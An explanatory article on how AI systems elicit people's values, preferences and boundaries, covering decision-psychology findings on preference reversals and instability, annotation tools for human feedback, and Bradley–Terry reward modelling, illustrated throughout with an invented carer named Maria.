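# Value elicitation interfaces: how non-expert users tell an AI system what they value, prefer and refuse

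## What people are asked to state, and where their answers go

A value elicitation interface is a screen, form or conversation that asks people what they value, prefer or refuse, and records their answers. Most people who use an AI assistant have seen one. A chatbot may show two replies and ask which is better, or a pop-up may ask whether the assistant can read the calendar. A settings page may offer a slider between "formal" and "casual", or an empty box for standing instructions. Companies and researchers use the answers to change how a system behaves, sometimes for the person who gave them and sometimes for everybody. The record, such as a click, a number or a sentence, usually contains much less than the person had in mind. Researchers call this kind of short, fixed record of a judgement a label. Interfaces vary a lot in how much of a person's view they record and how that record is used.

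Maria, an invented user, relies on an assistant to help organise her father's care. It books his carers, drafts emails to the clinic and reminds her about prescriptions. Maria values her father's independence, prefers short, frank messages to long, gentle ones, and never wants the assistant to write to her brother. She could type all three into one settings box, where they would look like the same kind of wish, but the first is a value, the second a preference and the third a refusal.

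### Values, preferences and boundaries

A value is something a person holds to matter in itself and uses as a criterion when choosing. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed an influential theory of ten basic human values. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) writes that values carry over from one situation to the next and serve as standards for judging actions and people, and that each person ranks them by importance. Maria's concern for her father's independence, for example, comes up when she compares care homes, when he wants to keep driving, and when someone suggests a camera in his kitchen. Schwartz adds that people are rarely conscious of how values influence their everyday decisions, and that they notice their values when an action sets one against another. This is a problem for form designers, because Maria may not think to mention independence until someone suggests a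 camera that would keep her father safe but also watch him in his own kitchen.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are comparative, unlike judgments that something is "good" or "desired", which evaluate one thing alone. So "Maria prefers short, frank messages" is incomplete without the alternative (long, gentle ones) and the situation. She wants frank messages when she reads on her phone at work, but she might well want gentle ones on the night after her father has had a fall.

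A boundary is a limit on what the system may do, which gains elsewhere are not meant to outweigh. Its closest relative in philosophy is the side constraint, from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives an example: A may not kill B, even if killing B is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z. The constraint limits A's own actions rather than giving A the goal of minimizing killings, which killing B would serve. Similarly, if Maria only had the goal that her brother should hear as little as possible, one short email to him today might be worth sending to prevent three phone calls from the care agency. Her boundary rules out the email. The entry also separates claims that others may override if they compensate the holder (a "liability rule") from claims that only the holder's consent can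 lift (a "property rule"). Maria's ban is of the property kind. She can lift it whenever she likes, but an assistant that breaks it can't make up for that by saving her time.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, and observed that the literature uses "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They propose that a person's values, such as independence, lead to goals in a particular context, such as staying in her flat this winter, and that values and goals together lead to preferences between options, such as a stairlift over a move. Preferences don't reliably reveal values, since somebody who sees only that she chose the stairlift can't tell whether she cares about independence or thrift. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues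 (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, describe a digital assistant that knows its owner's past decisions but not the values behind them. When a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, the assistant politely refuses because its owner has always refused such requests, though this time the owner would have put care for the student above the rule.

The definitions are easy to apply to Maria's three sentences, but harder to apply to a preference that serves no value. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't want music or news and gets nothing out of it. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, argue that this man has no reason to turn radios on and, strictly, no desire to either, because nothing about the prospect attracts him. In 1938 the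 economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices alone, and by that standard the man has a preference. If a preference is an evaluation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has it, he has only a habit. Maria may have a habit too, since she tends to tap the left of two drafts shown side by side because her thumb is there. She also likes the time of an appointment to come before the date. That is a real ranking and she would stand by it, but it serves nothing else she cares about. A log of her taps doesn't show whether she chose a draft because of where her thumb was, its date format or her considered liking for frankness.

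A value can fail to decide between the available options. Suppose Maria's father has a stroke, and the only places free are in two nursing homes with the same locked doors and fixed mealtimes. Independence favours neither, so she picks the one nearer her flat. Anyone who inferred her values from that choice would conclude that she values a short drive, though she still cares about his independence. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), which sets out the theory behind a large cross-national survey, gives the example of people who value independence, who "despair when they are helpless to protect it". Maria's value shows in that despair and in her wish that the assistant tell her at once if a place with a garden door comes free, neither of which would emerge from comparing the two homes.

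Some stated boundaries are really strong preferences. People often say "never" when they mean "hardly ever", so a better test is to raise the stakes and see what Maria says. If she would let the assistant write to her brother to save herself an hour on the phone, she has a strong preference that she will trade for convenience. If her father is in intensive care and only her brother knows which drugs her father reacts to, she may well agree too, but this case is less clear. Nozick faced the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes him for never explaining why rights always override well-being, except perhaps where they would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". An exception for emergencies seems compatible with a boundary as long as ordinary gains, such as a hundred saved hours on the phone, can't add up to an emergency. But Maria can't state that exception in an interface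 that offers only "allow" and "don't allow".

### Three routes from an answer to behaviour

Maria's answer can change what an AI system does by being used to train the model, stored in a profile that the model reads, or turned into a rule that other software enforces.

**Training.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many judgements of the form "A is better than B" and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. They then adjust the assistant so that its outputs score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and learns directly from the pairs. Either way, Maria's tap on the frank draft is pooled with everyone else's, and the adjusted model then serves people who never saw the question. Her own assistant becomes only as frank as the pool makes it. The pool may also be narrow. *Toward a Theory of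 Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes the researchers who trained GPT-3 on human judgements in 2022, who admitted aligning it to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". A mistaken answer is hard to take back. Maria would have to notice the mistake, and the company would have to find her answer in the data and train again, because her tap has no separate place in the finished model that anyone could edit. Training also makes no sense for her boundary about her brother, because it applies only to her.

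**A profile.** The system can also store what Maria said, as a line of text or a profile entry, and give it to the model each time it replies to her. Her answer then affects her and the people the assistant deals with on her behalf. If the product lets her see the line, she can edit it, and the change applies from the next reply. She can't object to an entry that the system inferred from her behaviour if she doesn't know about it. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) judge that personalisation works in practice for general preferences, such as a favourite programming language or a liking for bullet points. They expect it to fail where the user faces an unfamiliar task with no history to draw on, and where preferences shift between tasks or over time. Both are true of a daughter whose father has just had a stroke. A stored sentence also doesn't guarantee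 the behaviour, because the model reads "never write to my brother" along with the rest of its input and may give it too little weight.

**A rule.** Finally, software outside the model can check each action and block some of them. If the brother's address is on a list, the mail program refuses to send anything there, whatever the model writes. The rule affects Maria's account, or everyone under it if an employer or the company sets it. If she controls the setting, she can reverse it in seconds, and she can test it by trying to send a message. The block applies literally to one address, so it doesn't cover the family group chat or the new address her brother opens in March, and it doesn't lift itself when her father is in intensive care. A rule can't directly enforce her value, because "his independence" is not something a mail program can look for. Someone would first have to turn it into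 particular forbidden actions, such as ordering a camera without asking.

People who answer these questions rarely learn how their answers will be used. Buttons for choosing between two replies look the same whether a click trains a model, updates a profile or has no effect.

### What non-experts know and don't know

A non-expert user is a person with no training in machine learning or software, though they may be an expert in other things. Maria can tell which of her father's silences mean pain, and no engineer is in a position to overrule her on that. But she doesn't understand the system that is asking her questions.

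Researchers in human-computer interaction have long used the term "gulf of execution" for users' difficulty in working out how to do what they want, and "gulf of evaluation" for their difficulty in interpreting the result. For prompt-based systems such as ChatGPT, *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) added a "gulf of envisioning", in which users don't know what the model can do, how to tell it what they need, or what to expect back and how to judge it. Although models have improved since then, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this gulf as an open problem. It describes users who leave necessary detail out of their prompts, though the study it cites for this dates from 2023. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people tried a prototype that let them correct single steps of an AI agent's work.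 All of them found this useful, but five hesitated to make edits because they couldn't foresee how a change would affect later steps. Three had trouble turning their goals into instructions and left out assumptions and constraints that the agent should have worked under. These are small numbers from an early trial, but the participants could at least see the agent's steps, whereas someone who clicks "this reply is better" sees no consequences of that choice.

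Not knowing what a system can do leads people to expect too much or too little of it. Jo and colleagues point out that because assistants sound fluent, users often assume the model will fill in goals they left unsaid, while other users fall back on generic commands and never discover how specifically the system could help. Maria may not know that the assistant could draft each message in two tones and let her choose on the day. In that case, her answer, "short and frank", was to a narrower question than she would have liked.

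Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with technical training, and an engineer arranging care for his own father would share it. Jo and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for advice on productivity without realising that the trouble is burnout. McKinlay and colleagues cite findings that people are poor at putting preferences into explicit statements or numbers, can't mentally compare enough scenarios to cover every eventuality, and struggle to express values away from concrete examples. They found no research that explicitly tried to improve how people express values, goals or preferences, but they searched only computer science papers up to November 2023 that matched terms around value alignment. They also point to value-sensitive design, an older tradition that treats eliciting values as a core part of designing a system.

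### What alignment research counts as a value

Much depends on what researchers take a value to be, which Smart and colleagues examined by surveying the literature. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback. They sorted these by citations, removed papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the co-authors read each paper and filled in a form of 13 questions, most of which allowed one of two answers or "not applicable". The team wrote the first draft of the form assuming that papers on value alignment would engage with human values, but so few did that they added a question about it.

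Of the 94 papers in the review, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. In 82%, preferences stood in for values, though whether they can do so is disputed, and 9% based values on principles. Hegemann and colleagues report the same 79% and 82% figures. The review also found that 90% of the papers treated values as measurable and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. In the Maria example, the methods in most of these papers could record her liking for frank messages, but could take account of her father's independence only as far as her choices reflected it.

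The count of papers that treat values as preferences or principles is more reliable than the count of papers that don't define value. Smart and colleagues put agreement between readers at around 85% overall, but the 15 agreement figures they list average about 70%. Readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles, and 75% of the time on whether it defines value. Two readers who each answered "no definition" at random for 79% of papers would agree on about 67% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.22 for the question about definitions, against 0.47 for the one about preferences. So the 79% figure for papers with no definition is rough, and depends a good deal on what a reader accepts as a description of values.

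The 82% also depends on how the sample was chosen. All four starting papers train models on human preferences, so the papers that cite them were likely to lean toward preferences too. McKinlay and colleagues included only papers that tried to define value alignment, and found that most of them drew their notion of values from Schwartz's theory. The 82% therefore best describes the research that grew up around preference training, which is also the research behind the reply buttons that Maria sees.

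## Whether people have settled values before they are asked

A form that asks a user whether they prefer short or long messages assumes that they already have a preference. Psychologists who study decisions have doubted this since the early 1970s, when experiments showed that people often rank the same two options differently depending on how the experimenter asks. If the doubt is justified, some of the clicks used to train models and some of the preferences saved in user profiles record answers that people made up on the spot.

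In *The Construction of Preference*, Paul Slovic describes three views of values, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated with a story about three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. Similarly, people may have values as they have a body temperature, and report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second calls pitches as they are, and people may likewise know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," and people may often form a value or preference while they answer. Slovic thinks the evidence fits this third view best. A preference formed this way, and not held beforehand, is called a constructed preference.

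Maria's case suggests that each view could be right about different questions. She knows that she doesn't want the assistant to write to her brother, much as she knows that seven eights are fifty-six. She does like frank messages, but she reports this preference a bit differently on a bad day. She had never compared nursing homes before her father's stroke, so if a form asks her to rank two of them, she will probably work out the ranking as she fills it in.

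Doubt that people have settled values before they are asked has a long history in research on measuring values. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Knowing What You Want*, called it an "article of faith" among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, and that careful questioning can bring these out. On that assumption, the method of asking does not affect the answers. The report *Measuring labile values* ("labile" means easily changed) argues that when people have no well-formed values on a matter, the method may do much to shape their answers, and the person asking can cause random errors, systematic errors or judgements that are too extreme.

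In 1991 Baruch Fischhoff asked "Is there anything in there?" about the values that researchers try to elicit. Fischhoff argued that researchers in each discipline start from their own assumption about what values people already hold, and so run their own risk of reading too much or too little into people's answers. One survey question Fischhoff quoted asked people to remember the last time they had tired easily and to say how much they would have paid to avoid it that once. People dislike being tired, but few have a price in mind for avoiding it before they are asked.

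### Two ways of asking, two rankings

The experiments behind this doubt test procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking. Slovic explains it with weights. You can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on either side of a pan balance or by weighing each one on a sliding scale, and both methods give the same order. In AI interfaces, asking which of two replies is better works like a pan balance, and a star rating or slider works like a sliding scale. A company that treats clicks and ratings as evidence of one underlying preference relies on procedure invariance.

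Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic tested it on gamblers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, in a study they published in 1973. In a typical pair of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each, the options were:

- **Safer bet:** 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, 1 in 12 of losing 24.
- **Long shot:** 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, 10 in 12 of losing 5.

Both bets gain 9 chips on average. Participants first chose between them, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% set a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Choosing one option but putting a higher price on the other is called a preference reversal.

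Since 87% and 88% are almost the same, knowing which of these two bets a person chose tells you almost nothing about which one they priced higher. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because careless answers should err in both directions, and if choices split evenly, the figures imply that at most about 11% of those who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher.

A person with reversed preferences can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she prefers the safer bet but prices it at 12 chips and the long shot at 20. If she trades at those prices, an experimenter can sell her the long shot for 20, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 12. She has then lost 8 chips and holds neither bet, and the experimenter can start again. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants kept giving answers that allowed this.

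In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding of preference reversals as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists and might have made people behave oddly. The reversals persisted when they added incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, and had economists run the study.

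The two remaining explanations were that people's preferences run in a circle or that choosing and pricing measure different things. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two by adding a cash sum between a person's two prices, such as 15 chips in the example above. The woman has already chosen the safer bet over the long shot, and now she chooses between 15 chips and each bet in turn.

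| 15 chips or the long shot? | 15 chips or the safer bet? | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long shot | 15 chips | Her choices run in a circle |
| 15 chips | 15 chips | She priced the long shot too high |
| Long shot | Safer bet | She priced the safer bet too low |
| 15 chips | Safer bet | Both prices are off |

"Too high" and "too low" mean only that a person's price disagrees with their choice, since nothing shows that the choice is the true preference. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. By far the most common cause was a price for the long shot that was too high, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals.

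Tversky and colleagues favour an explanation based on compatibility between the options and the answer scale. When people have to answer with a sum of money, they give more weight to the parts of the option that are sums of money. They start from the 79 chips and adjust downward for the poor odds, but not far enough. If this is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tried bets with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Matching money with money can't explain the reversals that remained.

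Some of the remainder may come from the way people choose. In one problem, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people look for a reason when they choose, and "it saves more lives" is a good one, whereas filling in a number forces them to trade lives against money.

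Maria could run into the same effect. Suppose one care agency lets her father come and go as he likes and another costs £200 a month less. If she compares the two side by side, she may well pick the first, because she can justify it by her father's independence. If a slider asks how much extra she would pay each month for flexible hours, she may stop at £80. An assistant that learned from her choice would book a different agency from one that learned from the slider.

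### The same question, ten times over

Preference reversals arise when the question changes, but a simpler test is to ask the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, using the kind of pairwise comparison that AI researchers use to learn people's moral views. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients who needed a kidney and chose which patient in each pair should get the only one available.

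In the smaller study, the patients differed in the years of life they stood to gain, their dependent children, their past drinking and their criminal record. In the larger one, they differed in years gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards, and weight. Most pairs were random, but the same six appeared in every session, twice per session in the larger study. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients left to right and shuffled the order of the features to make the repeats harder to notice. They intended three of the six pairs to be easy to agree on and three to be controversial. The analysis covers only people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the smaller study and 52 in the larger.

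One of the easy pairs in the larger study compared a patient who would gain 20 years of life and be able to work 30 hours a week with a morbidly obese patient who would gain 10 years and not be able to work. Nearly everyone gave the kidney to the first patient every time. In a controversial pair, Patient A was underweight, would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B was obese, would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years and could work twice as many hours. The answers split 53 to 47.

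Stability was the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that matched the answer they gave more often. It was at least 99% on the easy pairs and between 86% and 90% on the controversial pairs, so 10 to 14% of answers to the controversial pairs went against the person's usual one. (The paper's abstract gives a wider range, 10 to 18%.) The lowest possible score is 50%, and someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 repetitions would score about 59% on average. Based on the averages and their spread, a person shown the same controversial pair twice would give different answers an estimated one time in five. Individuals ranged from complete consistency to an even split, and only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent on all six pairs.

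These figures may overstate how consistently ordinary users answer. In the larger study, 30 of the 82 people who signed up gave too few answers to be included, and those who stayed were probably more careful. Some may also have recognised a pair and repeated their earlier answer from memory.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for causes of the inconsistent answers. Haste doesn't seem to be one, since on the controversial pairs people took longer when they went against their usual answer (a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6). Accidental choices don't explain it either, because a pop-up in the larger study asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients also didn't matter much, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did.

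The closeness of the decision mattered more. The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, in which each patient's score is a weighted sum of the patient's features, and a larger gap between two scores makes a person more likely to choose the higher-scoring patient. They estimated each participant's weights from their answers and compared the score gaps with how consistently the participant answered repeated pairs. On the controversial pairs, people answered more consistently when their own score gap was larger (correlation 0.43). This is somewhat circular, because the repeated pairs were also used to estimate the weights, and wavering on a pair pulls its two scores together. Even so, the result agrees with the longer response times.

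For each participant they also trained a separate model on every session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the method, because a single session gives a model too little data. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without wavering, two models of the same participant agreed only 89% of the time. People's wavering therefore accounts for about 9 of the 20 points of disagreement between sessions, and the method for about 11.

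People may have wavered because they had no settled view on the close cases and formed one each time, or because they had a settled view that the two patients had about equal claims and still had to pick one. Answers to a form that offers only A and B can't show which explanation is right. Boerstler and colleagues raise the second possibility, and add that the patients themselves would hardly be indifferent. They also note that their samples were small and mostly American, and that the participants had nothing at stake. Doctors might have answered differently. Wavering also limits how well any model, however good, can appear to predict a person.

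### Does it follow that there is nothing to elicit?

Some people go from these findings to the conclusion that elicitation is pointless. The argument runs:

1. If a person had a preference before the question, equivalent ways of asking would bring out the same ranking, apart from random slips.
2. People's rankings shift systematically with the way of asking.
3. So they had no preference before the question.
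4. A question can only elicit what was there before.
5. So there is nothing to elicit.

People plainly have some rankings before anyone asks, though there is strong evidence that others shift. Slovic limits the claim that rankings shift to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgery, jobs and homes. In *Preference Change Through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) recall a comedy sketch in which an inquisition offers its victims cake or death, and remark that no psychological trick would change anybody's mind about that. The easy kidney pairs, with their 99% stability, are a more realistic example of settled rankings.

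Even among gamblers, preference reversals aren't inevitable. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether in 1994, eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. These results show that people can settle on a ranking, but not that they had one beforehand, since they could become consistent by adjusting either their choices or their prices to match the other. Economists can still take the results as a sign that a real preference emerges once people have reason to think. Few interfaces have the repetition, feedback or penalties that these markets used.

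Experience can also steady preferences without penalties. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) used unpleasant noises because nobody had preferences about them yet. Their 84 students could earn points towards their pay by listening to sounds that differed in loudness and length. First, some students only read descriptions of the sounds, some also heard them, some made easy choices between two sounds, and some made hard choices with real trade-offs. Then all the students compared a new set of sounds in pairs. Preferences settled fastest among those who had faced the trade-offs, and two further studies found that making choices, and repeating them, also made preferences steadier. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct preferences when they are new to a field, and that the economists' view that people already have preferences fits experienced people quite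 well.

After three years of emails from the clinic, Maria's preference for short ones is probably about as settled as it will get, while her ranking of nursing homes is new. But repeated questions aren't enough by themselves to settle a preference, since the kidney participants still had more than a few doubts after seeing the same pair up to 20 times. Hoeffler and Ariely's students had to listen to the noise they chose, whereas the kidney participants never learned the outcomes of their choices.

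The weakest step in the argument is from "no ranking beforehand" to "nothing to elicit", because people can have values without having ranked their options. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) notes that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, and argues that people construct specific preferences from more basic values. Schwartz's theory, in which values carry over from one situation to the next, also allows for this. Maria's concern for her father's independence can be steady even though she still has to work out what it means for a kitchen camera.

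Some experimental evidence suggests that people's values can stay the same while their answers change. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues had people choose between apartments and also rate how attractive they were, and the two methods ranked the apartments differently. The researchers could explain the difference by assuming that people changed their strategy, or the weight they gave each attribute, between tasks, but not the value they placed on the attributes themselves. A different model might also fit the data. But if this one is right, ratings and choices are both evidence about the same set of values, provided you know how each task distorts the answers.

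Others argue that researchers have misinterpreted these answers. According to *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, people who name a sum in a survey about a public good, or as jurors setting punitive damages, are expressing how strongly they feel rather than an economic preference. That would explain why the sums hardly change with the size of the good and vary so much from person to person. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that people have plenty of environmental values but too few opportunities to express them. On both accounts, people have attitudes or values to elicit, but a form that demands a number or a ranking is a bad way to elicit them.

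The findings support only the narrower conclusion that, on hard and unfamiliar questions, one answer is weak evidence of what a person would say if the question were asked in another form or on another day. The answer may still be decent evidence of what they care about.

### Neutral instrument or partner

If people already know their values and only have to recall them, the design of the interface hardly matters. An empty text box is enough, and the system should treat the answer as final. This view fits Maria's ban on writing to her brother.

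If people have values but report them with error, the interface is a measuring instrument, and its designers should find and remove the sources of error. They would shuffle the order of options, use neutral wording, ask important questions more than once, and avoid answer scales that favour one attribute. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions where the stakes are high and the answer isn't obvious, and think a single survey is adequate where 80 to 90% stability is enough. Repetition takes the user's time, and Maria might rate the same two drafts twice but won't do it on ten evenings.

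If people construct preferences while answering, no wording is neutral, and a more careful questionnaire can't solve the problem. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, compare the designer of such a survey to an architect, who builds something defensible, rather than an archaeologist, who uncovers what is already there. They wanted surveys to work more like tutorials, which take people through the parts of a complex value and help them combine them. An interface of this kind helps Maria form her answer. It shows her the trade-offs, points out when her slider contradicts her choices, and asks which of the two she would stand by, perhaps in a conversation.

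In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel describe two "public value forums" on long-term energy policy that they held with laypeople in West Germany. The forums combined group discussion with formal methods of measuring values. Participants saw where their answers under different methods conflicted and resolved the conflicts themselves, instead of having an instrument average the answers or treat one of them as an error.

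An assistant that helps people form their values also influences them, which a measuring instrument is not supposed to do. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's worry about doctors who try to respect patients' autonomy by giving them information and leaving the decision to them. If patients form their preferences while the doctor is informing them and framing the options, the doctor is helping to make the decision. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but had no simple rules for it. The assistant that asks Maria about a kitchen camera is in a similar position. It has to mention either her father's falls or his privacy first, and the order can affect her answer because she doesn't have a settled one.

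## How annotation tools turn a judgement into a label

Companies that train AI systems on human judgements need many thousands of them in a form that a program can read. They collect them with annotation tools, which are web pages where annotators, who are usually paid, read examples and record a verdict on each. The tool stores the same click whether the annotator had a settled view or made one up on the spot.

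Suppose Maria does annotation work in the evenings to help pay for her father's carers. Her screen shows a message from a stranger who needs to tell his sister that their mother can no longer live alone. Below it are two drafts he could send, and Maria has to pick the better one. Draft A gives the news in four blunt sentences. Draft B is four gentle paragraphs long and doesn't give the news until the third.

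### From a prompt to a number

Other people made most of the decisions about this task before Maria saw it, starting with the prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that annotators wrote some of the prompts for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that led to ChatGPT, and customers typed others. The drafts come from a model, usually the one in training or a closely related one. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that models differ in their writing patterns, so judgements on a model's own output are more useful for training it. Maria would have sent two sentences and suggested a phone call, but she can only choose from what this model wrote. Lambert also points out that the model can learn from the comparison even when both answers are wrong.

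Guidelines then define "better" for Maria. The company buying the data agrees them with the firm that supplies the annotators, and they are often long and full of special cases. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes a full set, written for 16 annotators who compared research reports. The set covers four dimensions of quality and lists good and bad signs for each. The researchers left out weights because they wanted to learn how people trade the dimensions off. They also ran a calibration step first, so that everyone would understand the dimensions the same way.

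Under guidelines like these, Maria's job is to apply a standard, and her own preference for frankness may not count. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values.

Reading is the largest part of the work. According to *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an annotator comparing two long answers has to understand the conversation, read both answers, match the corresponding passages, judge each difference, and combine those judgements into one. The tool records only that overall judgement.

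In the tool for comparing research reports, every annotator has to pick a winner, with no option for a tie, and explain the main reason in one to three sentences. At least three people judge each pair and the majority decides, which the researchers expect to resolve any remaining ambiguity. If one annotator picks a blunt draft and two pick a gentle one, the dataset will list the gentle one as the winner.

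Finally, developers train the reward model on many such winners and losers. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), developers who rely on the model's scores assume that each annotator has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that merging annotators' choices recovers the true signal when they disagree. The paper accepts that these assumptions are roughly right for some judgements. But it argues that clicks range from reports of stable preferences to choices with no preference behind them, and that the field has no tools yet for telling which is which. Maria's two colleagues may have outvoted her because she made a mistake or because their taste differs from hers, and a majority vote is a good remedy only for mistakes.

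### The screens in use

The standard task is to choose between two answers. In the tool that Anthropic built for its early work on Claude, published in 2022, annotators talked to a model and compared two replies on an eight-step scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The scale had no middle step for a tie. Lambert notes that Anthropic then reduced each comparison to a winner and a loser to train its reward model.

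OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT used one page to rate a single answer from 1 to 7 and label its other properties, and another to rank all the answers to a prompt from best to worst. According to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026), there were between four and nine answers to rank, and the training program split each ranking into pairs. One ranking could therefore produce between 6 and 36 labels.

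Ordinary users see simpler annotation tools. ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies and asks which is better, without guidelines or pay. Lambert reproduces an example in which the two replies said almost the same thing, so someone in a hurry might click either to get on with the conversation. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors compare models, also has a "tie" button. Thumbs up and thumbs down record a verdict on a single reply. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures, and the company can treat the one the user selects as the winner.

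| Screen | What the person does | What training usually takes from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two answers | Picks one, sometimes with a tie button | The winner |
| Strength scale | Marks how much better one answer is | The winner |
| Ranking page | Puts several answers in order | Every pair in the order |
| Rating page | Scores one answer, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 | Pairs of a higher-rated and a lower-rated answer, if anything |
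| Thumbs | Approves or disapproves of one answer | A good or bad mark for that answer |

According to Lambert (September 2026), the two-answer screen and the thumbs are still widely used. Recent research tools vary the two-answer screen. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses three buttons, for response A, response B and a tie. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a tool in which judges first score each answer alone on things like safety and factual grounding, then compare the answers side by side, which keeps minimum requirements separate from preferences. The tool also shows judges an analysis of what the user wanted, written by the model being trained, which could steer them towards that model's reading of the question.

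Annotation tools still collect ratings of single answers, often to supplement comparisons. It isn't public whether OpenAI still uses its two InstructGPT pages. Companies say little about their tools, and as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Developers now also use AI systems as judges, so outsiders don't know how many of the labels behind the latest models come from people.

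### From choices to scores

A click records which of two answers a person preferred, but a reward model has to give each answer a number. The usual way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Boerstler and colleagues also fitted to their participants' choices between kidney patients. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that A's chance of being picked over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, the model predicts that people will pick A three times out of four.

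Developers work with the logarithms of the strengths, which they call scores or rewards and write as r. In that form the model becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 75% of annotators pick the blunt draft, exp(−(r_A − r_B)) equals 1/3, so the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of 2.20 means 90% pick the higher-scored draft. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

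The model also predicts choices between pairs nobody has compared. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 2.20, so A should beat C 90% of the time. This is useful if people rank answers on one scale. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit their choices.

In practice the reward model is itself a language model with a small extra part that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Training penalises it by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice that the annotator actually made. Suppose three annotators in four picked A:

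- With a gap of 0, the average penalty is 0.69.
- With a gap of 1.10, it is 0.56, the lowest possible.
- With a gap of 3, it is 0.80, because the one vote for B now counts as a big surprise.

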